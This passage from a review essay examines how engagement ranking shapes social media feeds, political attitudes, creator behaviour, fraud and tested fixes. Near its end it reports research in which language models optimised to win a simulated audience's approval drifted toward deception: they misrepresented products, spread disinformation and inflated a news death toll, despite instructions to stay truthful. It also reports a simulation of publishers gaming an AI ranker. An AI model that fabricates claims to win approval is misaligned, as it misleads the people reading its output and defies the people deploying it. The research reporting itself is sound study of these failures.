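If behaviour is a poor guide to the political posts people want, an alternative is to ask them. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed built this way for each person, using the roughly 20 tweets that person had rated. They scored a tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then filled the feed with the ten highest-scoring tweets.

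This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other side. A person who chose every post deliberately could therefore have a more pleasant feed and still read about as much abuse of their opponents.

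Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what readers said they wanted to see and, when scores tied, put the less hostile tweets first instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility without filling the feed with posts from the reader's own side. Ties were common because there were only three possible answers, so the ranking could reduce hostility while still respecting what readers said they wanted.

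Nobody used either version. The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets, and Twitter's engagement ranking had already selected half of them. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts from the other side, which people might be happy to see. It would also have to predict most people's answers, as YouTube does.

Brady and colleagues tested their alternative on real users. The diversified feed showed people less toxic content, less moral outrage and fewer political posts than the engagement feed did. Some of this was inevitable, because the researchers had programmed the feed to demote toxic posts. People did not seem to miss the toxic posts, which is a more informative result. After the election, users of the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

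One part of the design failed in a way consistent with Goodhart's law. The diversified feed was supposed to promote constructive political discussion, yet it showed slightly less of it than the engagement feed. The researchers used an automated score to identify constructive posts, and about 10 per cent of the posts that passed also expressed moral outrage. A post might argue carefully for a policy and then condemn its opponents. The engagement feed promoted outrage, so it also promoted these posts. When the researchers removed them from the analysis, the difference between the feeds shrank considerably.

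The limit on frequent posters caused the rest of the problem. These users posted more toxic content than others, but also more content that counted as constructive. Demoting them reduced both, which worked against the rule promoting constructive posts.

### Do feeds change political views?

The largest experiment on this question ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, randomly gave some users a chronological feed for three months and compared them with users who kept the normal one. The study included more than 20,000 people on each platform. They published it in *Science* in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*

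Users with the chronological feed spent less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. The researchers detected no effect on affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other) or on other political attitudes.

Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later challenged part of the comparison, also in *Science*. They pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election to reduce the spread of untrustworthy news, so for part of the experiment the "normal" feed was set to show less of it than usual. This objection matters most for the finding that the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content. The null result on polarisation may also not apply to the algorithm Facebook uses at other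 times, though the objection does not show that the usual algorithm polarises people.

Gauthier and colleagues identified another limitation of the Meta experiment, which only tested switching the algorithm off for people who had used it for years. If the algorithm had already changed their views or led them to follow different accounts, a few months without it might not reverse the effect. X let users choose between the two feeds, so the researchers could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

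The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. Of the 4,965 people who completed the experiment, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The table shows the effect of switching in each direction, in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

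| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| View that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The first four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. Of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A lack of data cannot explain why switching the algorithm off had no significant effects, because the group that started on the algorithmic feed was about three times as large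 as the group that started on the chronological one.

The accounts people followed are a likely explanation. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they had then gone back to the chronological feed, they would still have seen 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched. Long-standing users of the algorithm who switched it off kept following the same accounts. This would also help explain why leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment, while the chronological feed did not in 2020.

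The people who switched the algorithm on may also have been unusual. They had earlier chosen the chronological feed, and may have been more responsive to new content for reasons the researchers did not measure. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics made little difference to the results. Attitudes seemed to change mainly among Republicans and independents, though the experiment was too small to test this reliably.

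The difference between switching on and switching off can explain only part of the Meta result. It might explain why people's views on policy did not change, but at X affective polarisation did not change whether people switched the algorithm on or off. For the group that switched it on, the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect much larger than 0.04 standard deviations. Seven weeks of X's algorithm apparently changed what people thought about the news without making them dislike the other party more.

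A company that judged its feed by engagement alone would not notice that the feed had shifted politics to the right, because an engagement score does not record that effect. Such a shift is not in itself a proxy failure, and people will disagree about whether it is good or bad.

### Beliefs about other people

Brady and colleagues mainly studied what Bluesky users believed about one another. Users with the engagement feed came to think their own political side was more hostile to the other, especially after the election. This belief matters even if their own feelings stay the same, because someone who thinks everyone around them hates the other party may hesitate to say anything friendly about it.

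They also misjudged what others would tolerate, though not in the way the researchers had expected. On a 100-point scale, users of the engagement feed rated other people's acceptance of toxic political posts about 5 points lower than users of the chronological feed did. They saw more toxic posts, yet thought other users were less tolerant of them than those users really were. Brady suggested to Kellogg Insight that toxic posts often attract angry objections, and that readers take the fight as a sign of disapproval. (Northwestern's press release quotes him as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found the posts, which is the reverse, but the paper's figures agree with Kellogg Insight.)

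The diversified feed corrected some of this error, raising the ratings by 3 to 4 points compared with the engagement feed, although the difference was statistically significant only before the election. A feed full of arguments can make a community seem both angrier and stricter than it is, which complicates the idea that a hostile feed simply makes hostility seem normal.

### Effects on behaviour

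The engagement feed on Bluesky did not significantly change how often people liked, shared or posted toxic, political or emotional content. This is only limited evidence of no effect, because people rarely engaged with such content in any group. In response to a referee, Brady and colleagues calculated that for most kinds of content they could rule out only falls of more than about 50 to 70 per cent or rises of more than about 100 to 175 per cent. Engagement with political posts could have risen by half without the experiment detecting it.

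They also found no significant difference in how often people logged in, and argued that a less toxic feed need not drive users away. But the instructions required every participant to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so the login figures don't show how often people would have come back by choice. The better enjoyment ratings are stronger evidence for the researchers' argument.

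*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, an experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, found that toxicity keeps people on a platform. Their browser extension hid toxic content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements than people whose feeds the extension left alone. The content they wrote also became less toxic.

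This result is direct evidence that people respond to what they see, and it suggests that a platform may lose money by removing toxic posts. It does not show that users were worse off. In a related survey experiment, the researchers found that toxic content made people curious and that engaging content did not always make them better off. This resembles the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an item can hold someone's attention without being worth their time.

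How much activity a platform loses by showing fewer toxic posts may depend on what replaces them. An extension that hides posts leaves people with less to read, whereas a new ranking can show them other posts instead. This may be one reason Facebook saw no measurable fall in activity when it stopped rewarding angry reactions.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement about polarisation comes from asking people different questions at different times.

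| Study | What the researchers measured | When | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Whether a tweet made the reader feel worse about the other side | Straight after each tweet | Worse by 0.17 standard deviations |
| Brady and colleagues | How hostile people thought their own side was | Every week for eight weeks | More hostile, especially after the election |
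| Gauthier and colleagues | Partisanship and affective polarisation | After about seven weeks | No detectable change |
| Guess and colleagues | Affective polarisation | Over three months | No detectable change |

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that people's long-term feelings about political parties shifted when researchers changed how much partisan hostility appeared in their feeds. These feelings are harder to change than opinions about a current court case or a foreign war, and a tweet can annoy someone briefly without affecting them.

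Such effects may also be too small for many experiments to detect. A referee who assessed Brady and colleagues' plans mentioned an earlier study of news on social media that involved 17,635 people and changed affective polarisation by only 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations. With about 500 people in each group, as in the Bluesky experiment, a simple comparison would often show a difference that large by chance. Surveying the same people repeatedly reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

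Results also vary by platform and over time. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, whereas Bluesky's users lean to the left, so the same kind of ranking was applied to different posts. Bluesky's engagement feed amplified political content much more after the election than before it, although its rules had stayed the same. The number of posts on Bluesky also grew more than tenfold during the study, and a sample of recent arrivals expressed more outrage than established users. On commercial platforms, the company can change the algorithm during an experiment without telling the researchers.

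A chronological feed also varies from person to person, because it shows posts from the accounts each person follows. The algorithm may have recommended many of those accounts, so a comparison of chronological and algorithmic feeds can miss part of the algorithm's earlier influence, even when researchers measure everything else correctly.

All the experiments that assigned people to feeds are limited in a more basic way, because they changed what some people saw but left nearly everyone else's posts the same. Politicians, publishers and ordinary users still wrote for an audience that mostly had the usual feed. If they have learned from engagement ranking that anger attracts attention, their angry posts will appear in the chronological feed too.

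Suppose 30 per cent of posts in a platform's ranked feed are angry, compared with 20 per cent in its chronological feed. An experiment comparing the two feeds would measure a ranking effect of 10 percentage points. But if the whole platform had always used chronological feeds, people might have had less reason to write angry posts, and only 12 per cent of posts might be angry. The full effect of ranking would then be 18 points, nearly half of which the experiment would have missed.

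A small trial could also make a chronological feed look better than it would be in general use. Chronological feeds reward frequent posting, so if everyone had one, publishers might fill it with repetitive posts. To measure the full effect, a company would have to change the feed for an entire community or country and wait for the people who post to adapt.

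## How do creators, spammers and fraudsters adapt to engagement ranking?

When a platform tests a new ranking formula on a few users, creators have little reason to change what they post. Suppose the formula gives provocative videos 50 per cent more views, and the platform tries it on 1 per cent of its users. Someone who makes such videos gains only 0.5 per cent in total views, too little to notice. If the platform then releases the formula to everybody, the gain becomes 50 per cent, and creators have good reason to make more provocative videos, a response that would not have shown up in the test.

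Some people adapt honestly to a ranking formula, as when a scientist learns to put the main finding in the headline. Others game the formula or prey on users.

### A model of clickbait and quality

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete to have a platform recommend their posts. Each creator makes one post and chooses its quality and how many gaming tricks to use, such as a sensational title. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Users like quality and dislike tricks, and they skip any post that would leave them worse off than doing something else. The platform recommends the post with the highest engagement among those the user wouldn't skip.

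A simple version has two creators and identical users. Being recommended is worth 1 to a creator, a unit of quality costs 1, and tricks are free. The other quantities are:

user's gain = quality − (tricks ÷ tolerance) + 1

engagement = quality + tricks

The 1 in the first formula is the value of a basic post that took no effort. If users' tolerance is 1, a creator can add one unit of tricks to a basic post before users start to skip it. To add more, the creator has to compensate users with an equal amount of quality, which costs money. Neither creator can settle on a fixed level of quality, because the other could win by offering slightly more. In equilibrium, each picks a level of quality at random between 0 and 1 and adds as many tricks as users will tolerate.

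The table applies the paper's formulas to this case. It gives averages for the recommended post under engagement ranking and two alternatives.

| Ranking rule | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Highest quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Posts are as good under engagement ranking as under quality ranking, but creators also add tricks that cancel out all the benefit to users. Users would be better off with random recommendations, even though creators would then put no effort into either quality or tricks. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds whenever users are identical and a basic post has some positive value to them.

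Engagement ranking at least delivers engagement when users are identical, but it can fail to do even that when they differ. Suppose half the users tolerate almost no tricks and the other half have a tolerance of 0.5. A creator who adds tricks for the tolerant half loses the others, so each creator has to pick one group, and competing for only half the audience makes quality less worthwhile. A quarter of the time, both creators pick the tolerant group and the other users find nothing they will accept. Average engagement is about 0.41, compared with 0.67 under quality ranking. The formal proof covers a large number of user types, but the paper's numerical estimates suggest that the result also holds with two.

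Making gaming easier could give a platform better posts but less satisfied users. With identical users, the average quality of what people see falls as tricks take more effort, because creators put effort into tricks that they would have put into quality. The paper suggests that platforms might therefore improve quality by publishing their formulas, so that creators waste less effort working out how to game them. But users care about more than quality. If a unit of tricks takes 0.5 units of effort in the first example, average quality drops from 0.67 to 0.14, yet the user's gain rises slightly, from 0 to 0.08, because creators also use fewer tricks.

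The model's most doubtful assumption is that users can judge a post before they open it. Real clickbait often works because they can't. The model therefore leaves out clicks that users regret, the most familiar harm, and may understate the harm of engagement ranking. It also gives every creator the same abilities, so it can't represent a spammer who is unable to produce quality content. On the other hand, it compares engagement ranking with an ideal quality ranking that no platform can run, since quality is hard to observe. In a version of the model based on viewing time, engagement ranking also serves users better than random choice in some cases with two types of user.

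The model predicts that quality and tricks will appear together, since creators use quality to make up for the tricks. Immorlica and colleagues tested this on the tweets that Milli and colleagues had collected, using the author's anger as a measure of tricks and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The two had a weak positive correlation, 0.13 in the ranked feed. This is poor evidence for the prediction because likes are themselves a form of engagement, so the correlation may only reflect that angry tweets attract likes.

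### What writers change when they are paid for attention

*The Attention–Information Tradeoff* (Serra-Garcia, 2025) gives more direct evidence from an experiment with 149 professional freelance writers, who wrote short summaries of research on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate. They all worked from the same material, but the experiment randomly varied their goal and the terms of a $5 bonus. Some writers aimed to inform, and their bonus depended on whether a reader could answer questions about the research. Others aimed to make readers click for more, or to write something that readers would expect people to share.

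The writers who sought clicks or shares left out accurate information, especially about methods, and used the space to explain why the topic mattered to readers. They also used more than twice as many question marks and exclamation marks, but they did not write more falsehoods. Readers who saw only these summaries scored 6 to 7 percentage points lower on questions about the research.

However, the share of readers who clicked to learn more rose from 20 per cent to about 25 per cent, and those readers learned more. For summaries written for clicks, the two effects roughly cancelled out across all readers. Summaries written to be shared caused a small overall loss of knowledge. The harm fell on the majority who never clicked, who were more likely to believe, wrongly, that a study's participants represented the whole American population.

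The writers knew their work was part of a study, which may have made them more careful than usual. Serra-Garcia compared their headlines with those that news sites and blogs had written about the same research and found them similar in accuracy and style.

### What people learn from likes

Most people who post are unpaid, but they can see how many likes they get. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, tested whether people learn from this feedback to express outrage. They trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When someone's outraged tweets received twice the usual number of likes and shares, that person expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day.

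The researchers adjusted for how much people tweeted and for the feedback on their other tweets, but they could not rule out every other cause, so they ran two experiments with 240 people in all. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose one of two tweets to post in a simulated network, one outraged and one neutral, and saw how many likes it received. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them increasingly often. But the researchers had given participants an incentive to collect likes, so the result shows that people can learn which tweets earn likes, but not how much they would care about likes without that incentive.

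People also learned by watching others. Participants who first scrolled through a feed full of outrage were likely to choose an outraged tweet in the first round, before they had received any likes, and their later choices depended less on feedback. On Twitter, too, likes had a weaker effect on people whose networks were politically extreme.

Later studies have found a less consistent pattern:

- *Social Approval and Network Homophily as Motivators of Online Toxicity* reports that people's posts became more toxic after they received more likes, shares and replies.
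- Markowitz and Taylor (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, analysed 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with American conservatives. Upvotes on a hateful post predicted less hate in the person's next post but more in the following week. People may write their next post before they have seen most of the upvotes on the last one.
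- Yang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness*, followed the authors of a thousand hateful posts on Gab, a similar network. Likes led to less toxic posts in the short term, and dislikes led to more toxic ones for up to three months.

On Gab, toxicity also fell after posts that received no response. This could be partly because people who have just written something unusually hateful tend to write something milder next, whatever the reaction. Hate was also common on Gab and Parler, and the 2021 findings suggest that likes would matter less in such settings. None of these later studies assigned likes at random.

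In a field experiment with 4.9 million users, Twitter showed some people's tweets more often for two weeks, which brought them extra engagement. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) estimates that each extra like, share or reply led the average user to spend only 8.4 seconds more on the site over the following two weeks. The most responsive 1 per cent spent at least two minutes more. People also posted more, though the study did not examine what they posted. If a small minority accounts for most of the response, engagement may change a platform's content more by encouraging some people to post than by changing how everyone writes.

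Feedback can also encourage good contributions. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2024) compared users of the discussion site Reddit who had received positive feedback with similar users who had not. The first group posted slightly more often, their posts scored 57 per cent higher, and 2 per cent fewer of their posts were removed per day. But *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment on Reddit, found no increase in activity among people given symbolic awards for their posts. That study covered non-political forums and a single award, so it is weak evidence about the effect of years of likes for political anger.

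The evidence suggests that likes can teach people to express more outrage, but the measured effect is small and depends on who they are and what their network is already like. Brady and colleagues suggest that small effects could add up across a platform. They also found that the effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, so multiplying a daily effect of 2 or 3 per cent over several years would not give a reliable total.

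Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, studied Facebook's 2018 decision to give more weight to comments, reactions and shares. Using surveys from Italy and the United States, they compared people who relied on the internet for political information, especially Facebook, with people who did not. After the change, those who relied on the internet became more likely to report extreme views and showed more affective polarisation.

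This comparison can include effects that an experiment on individual feeds would miss, such as publishers changing what they write, but the two groups may also have diverged for other reasons. The study's model does not depend on creators adapting. It assumes that people with extreme views are more willing to like and share what they agree with, so giving more weight to likes and shares moves existing extreme items up the ranking.

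### Pages built for reach

Some operators set out to exploit the ranking from the start. In October 2019 Jeff Allen, a data scientist at Facebook, finished an internal report on troll farms, which run networks of pages and post provocative material to attract an audience. MIT Technology Review obtained the report and published its findings in September 2021. According to the extract reposted by Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2021), operators in Kosovo and Macedonia ran about 15,000 pages with mostly American audiences.

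Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) reports that troll-farm pages together reached that many Americans monthly and, as a single page, would have been the largest on Facebook by 40 per cent. They mainly targeted Christians, Black Americans and Native Americans. Three quarters of the people they reached had never followed any of the pages, but Facebook's ranking put the posts in their feeds.

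The operators optimised for engagement with little effort by copying posts that had already done well elsewhere. Like the newcomers in Hoffman's account of beacons, they did not need to know much about their audience. This harmed people who mistook the pages for part of their own community, and probably also genuine community pages that competed for the same places in the feed. The figure of 140 million measures reach, not harm. It counts people who saw at least one post in a month, and many of those posts may have been harmless.

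Image generators have since made such material cheaper to produce. *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) examined 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-made images. One image received 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. Facebook sometimes recommended the images to people who did not follow the pages, and some viewers did not realise the images were AI-made.

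The visible signal here was also engagement, including admiring comments on things that did not exist. Profit or status seemed to motivate the operators more than ideology. Some pages sent people to websites full of advertisements, which mainly wasted their time. Others tried to sell nonexistent products or collect personal details, which could do victims much more harm. A large following helped with both because it made a page look established.

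### Bought endorsements

Fraudsters can also buy signs of popularity instead of attracting real users. GitHub, the main website for sharing software code, lets users give a project a star, and programmers often treat the number of stars as a sign that other people have found the project useful. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2025), Hao He and colleagues looked for suspected fake stars in the site's records from 2019 to 2024 by searching for accounts that did almost nothing except give a star, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time.

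Researchers found about six million suspected fake stars on GitHub, with a sharp rise in 2024. Most of the projects involved were short-lived and spread malware, which harmed the people who downloaded it. Other buyers were promoting real software, often in AI or cryptocurrency, which put competitors who had earned their stars at a disadvantage. These buyers' fake stars attracted real ones for less than two months and then became a liability.

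Anyone can star a GitHub project for free, so stars lack the protection against faking that costly signals have in signalling theory. The benefit of buying stars is short-lived, which suggests that programmers look at more than the star count when they decide whether to keep using a project. That check comes too late for someone who has already run a malicious program. It also does little to deter the buyers who do the most damage. They expect GitHub to delete their projects within days, so, like Chapman's sociopaths, they have the least to lose when the signal stops working.

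### Scam advertisements

Fraudsters can also pay a platform to show their advertisements. In *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show* (2025), Reuters cited internal documents in which Meta projected, in late 2024, that about 10 per cent of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In one document, Meta estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud. In another, it estimated its income from this category at about $7 billion a year.

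Meta's advertising system favours higher bids and advertisements that people are predicted to respond to. A fake investment offer with a celebrity's face can do well on predicted response because a false promise can be more attractive than an honest one. Reuters reported that people who clicked on scam advertisements were likely to see more of them, because the system treated a click as a sign of interest. A click from someone who then sent money to a scammer looked the same as a click from a satisfied customer.

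According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems were at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. When they suspected fraud but were less certain, Meta charged the advertiser more for advertisements, as a deterrent. Meta earned money from each placement and had estimated how much, which distinguishes this case from the troll farms and the fake stars.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach. He called the 10 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate advertisements, but did not provide a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. Those figures show that Meta was acting against scams, but they don't measure how much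 money users were still losing.

### Content written for AI systems

Many people now get answers from AI systems that read web pages, so publishers have begun to write for those systems. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated many publishers doing this repeatedly. It used documents on six subjects, including shopping, news and debate, and ran 20 rounds for each.

In every round, a language model ranked the documents that could answer each question. The researchers then identified the five features that best distinguished the top 10 per cent, such as length, readability or the number of quotations. A second model rewrote some of the other documents to match the winners on those features, but was told not to change the facts. A third model scored the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. When the first model wrote an answer, it was much more likely to cite high-ranking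 documents.

At the start, documents that resembled the winners tended to be slightly better than the rest, but after 20 rounds this link had weakened in all six subjects. The correlation between resemblance and quality fell from 0.20 to 0.10 for general web pages and from 0.16 to 0.06 for news. When the researchers repeated the exercise with randomly chosen features, the correlation rose slightly for shopping and debate and fell by only 0.04 for news. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from pursuing what the ranking rewards rather than from rewriting itself.

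The winning features became less informative about quality, as the test scores did in Manheim and Garrabrant's school example. The documents themselves did not generally get worse, and in shopping they improved. The correlations were also low from the start, so the ranking had little accuracy to lose on this measure.

Gao and colleagues kept the ranking model fixed, whereas a real company would update it. Their simulated publishers also had unusually clear information about what the ranking rewarded, and almost all of them behaved honestly. An audit of 3,472 rewritten documents detected invented facts in 3.4 per cent. The simulation therefore mostly tests honest adaptation and mild gaming, and a population that included spammers could behave quite differently.

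### Language models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used two small language models, Qwen and Llama, instead of human writers. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. For each task, a model wrote two versions. Another language model played 20 people with different personalities, who each chose the version they preferred. The researchers then trained the writing model on the winning versions and, in one variant, on the simulated audience's stated reasons.

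The researchers compared each trained model with its original version in head-to-head contests, and used another language model to look for harmful content. The table gives the results for the variant that learned from the audience's reasons. A model unchanged by training would win 50 per cent of contests.

| Model and task | Contests won after training | Harm measured | Share of messages before | Share after |
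|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Training made deception more common in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Populist campaign rhetoric and posts that encouraged harmful behaviour also increased. One trained model inflated the number of deaths reported in a news article. The simulated audience saw only the competing messages, so it could not check them against the article or penalise invented claims.

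The paper's summary reports the last Qwen result as a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation. That figure is correct, but it does not show that more than 95 per cent of the posts still contained no disinformation. The summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the larger sales gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent.

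Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate and hardly more persuasive, while Llama's posts became both more popular and more truthful, so the results do not show that lying always helped. Real people confirmed part of the gain, preferring the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons. But nobody bought anything. Customers can return a product that does not match its description and leave a bad review, so a seller who depends on repeat business would have more reason to avoid false claims than this training gave the models.

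The human writers in Serra-Garcia's experiment did not invent more facts when they competed for attention, possibly because they cared about honesty or their reputation. The training method rewarded whatever the audience preferred, with no separate penalty for falsehood, so it could reinforce invented details as readily as clearer writing.

### Where adaptation becomes gaming

These responses differ in whether they would still work if the audience knew exactly what the creator had done. A clearer headline would still work, but a bought star or an advertisement for a nonexistent product would not. The freelancers' summaries fall in between. Readers might not mind a question mark in a headline, but they might object if they knew that the writer had left out how weak the evidence was.

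The standard does not settle every case. The same AI-made picture can entertain one viewer who does not care how it was made and deceive another who sincerely compliments an artist who does not exist. Outrage is also hard to judge, because a person who gets more likes for angry tweets and gradually writes more of them may mean every word, and their followers may welcome it.

A seller's intentions are also a poor guide to whether a sales pitch is honest when a language model writes it. A shopkeeper could tell a model to be truthful, train it on which pitches customers prefer, and never notice that it has begun to exaggerate. Customers would lose as much as if a dishonest seller had written the same words, even though the shopkeeper never meant to cheat them.

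## Which repairs have been tested, and how well do they work?

Platforms have most often tested repairs that replace the proxy, because they can try a new ranking signal in the A/B tests they already run. Other repairs keep the proxy but weaken the pressure to raise it, or change the incentives of the company that uses it.

### Asking people what they want

Surveys address the gap between what people do and what they want. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a day-long workshop where 18 people from industry and research compared what they had learned about ranking. Five of the seven platforms there already used surveys about individual posts. They ask a small random sample of users a question, such as whether a post was worth their time, and predict how everyone else would answer. YouTube does the same with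 its star ratings.

A platform can record whether someone clicks each time it shows a post, but people would soon tire of answering questions that often, so answers are sparse. One platform said its predictions of these answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real ones. If both followed a bell curve, the 1 per cent of posts with the highest predicted answers would have real answers averaging about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.7 for the 1 per cent with the highest real answers.

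Even weak predictions of how users would judge a post can be useful in ranking. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by its predictions of whether users would say they were "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

Survey answers depend heavily on wording. Several participants had found that people answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" People also rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, which is why YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

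Surveys are harder to game than clicks because creators cannot choose who receives them. But creators can still ask for high ratings, or try to raise the ratings a model predicts for their posts, since those predictions depend partly on engagement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can also search for an innocuous survey question that justifies a more controversial demotion. According to former employees, Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

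In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta have since tested a different question, asking people in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the video they had just seen. With the answers added, a model's accuracy in predicting whether someone would come back the next day rose from 78 to 83 per cent. Answers to "Was this video worth your time?" did not improve the prediction.

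The team then predicted the new answer for all users, promoted videos with a high prediction and demoted those with a low one. Over 14 days, visits per user rose by 0.03 per cent, while reported content fell by about 1.4 per cent and "not interested" responses by 2.6 per cent. These gains were small, but they involved no trade-off for Meta.

However, the question concerns the company's goal of bringing people back. That may well differ from giving people something worth their time, since "worth your time" did not help to predict whether they returned. For example, a video that feeds a habit could bring people back even if they don't think it was worth their time. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their short experiment does not establish any longer-term value to users.

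Platforms can sometimes survey users about the goal itself. The dating app Hinge, for example, asks users how their dates went, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*. A feed of videos has no equally clear result to ask about.

### Quality scores and longer tests

A post's quality score is the same for every viewer. Platforms get these scores from paid raters, from models trained on the raters' judgements, or from simple rules that detect spam and copied material. Many workshop participants had found that quality and predicted engagement were negatively correlated, especially for posts about politics and health. A platform that adds a quality score therefore usually expects to lose some engagement at first.

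Facebook measured how long that loss lasts by removing many of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Quality scores therefore seem to have reduced engagement slightly in the short run and increased it somewhat in the long run, much as sending fewer notifications did.

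Signals of dislike can also reveal low-quality posts. In 2022 Facebook began to predict which posts people would dismiss by clicking the small cross in the corner. Users then rated posts 3.3 per cent higher on "worth your time", and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10 per cent. But people sometimes block or report posts they merely disagree with, to lower their ranking for others. Platforms respond by capping the influence of such signals or by giving each user a trust score.

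Long-term retention (whether people keep coming back) is a better proxy than clicks, but optimising for it would not lead a platform to abandon engagement ranking. Several platforms have kept some users on a largely chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to stay. Measuring retention mainly helps a company find changes, such as more clickbait, that raise engagement now but lower it later.

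A platform might instead optimise well-being directly, but the effects of ranking on well-being are usually too small to guide everyday decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that large changes to a feed typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. An experiment needs roughly 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 shift to "meaningful social interactions", it found no change in well-being.

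### Ranking for agreement across divides

Bridging means favouring content that people on opposing sides both value, or that has qualities thought to ease division. Suppose 70 per cent of a platform's users are on the left and the rest are on the right. One post pleases 90 per cent of the left and 10 per cent of the right, and another pleases 55 per cent of each side. The first post has more approval overall, at 66 per cent against 55. A simple bridging rule that scores each post by its approval on the less favourable side gives the first post 10 and the second 55. Recruiting more left-wing supporters wouldn't raise the first post's score, because only more approval from the right would help.

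Twitter used this idea to choose which user-written notes to attach to misleading tweets, and its researchers found that readers rated notes supported by diverse users as more helpful. Applying it to a whole feed is harder because most posts never reach enough people on both sides, so researchers use language models to judge a post from its text.

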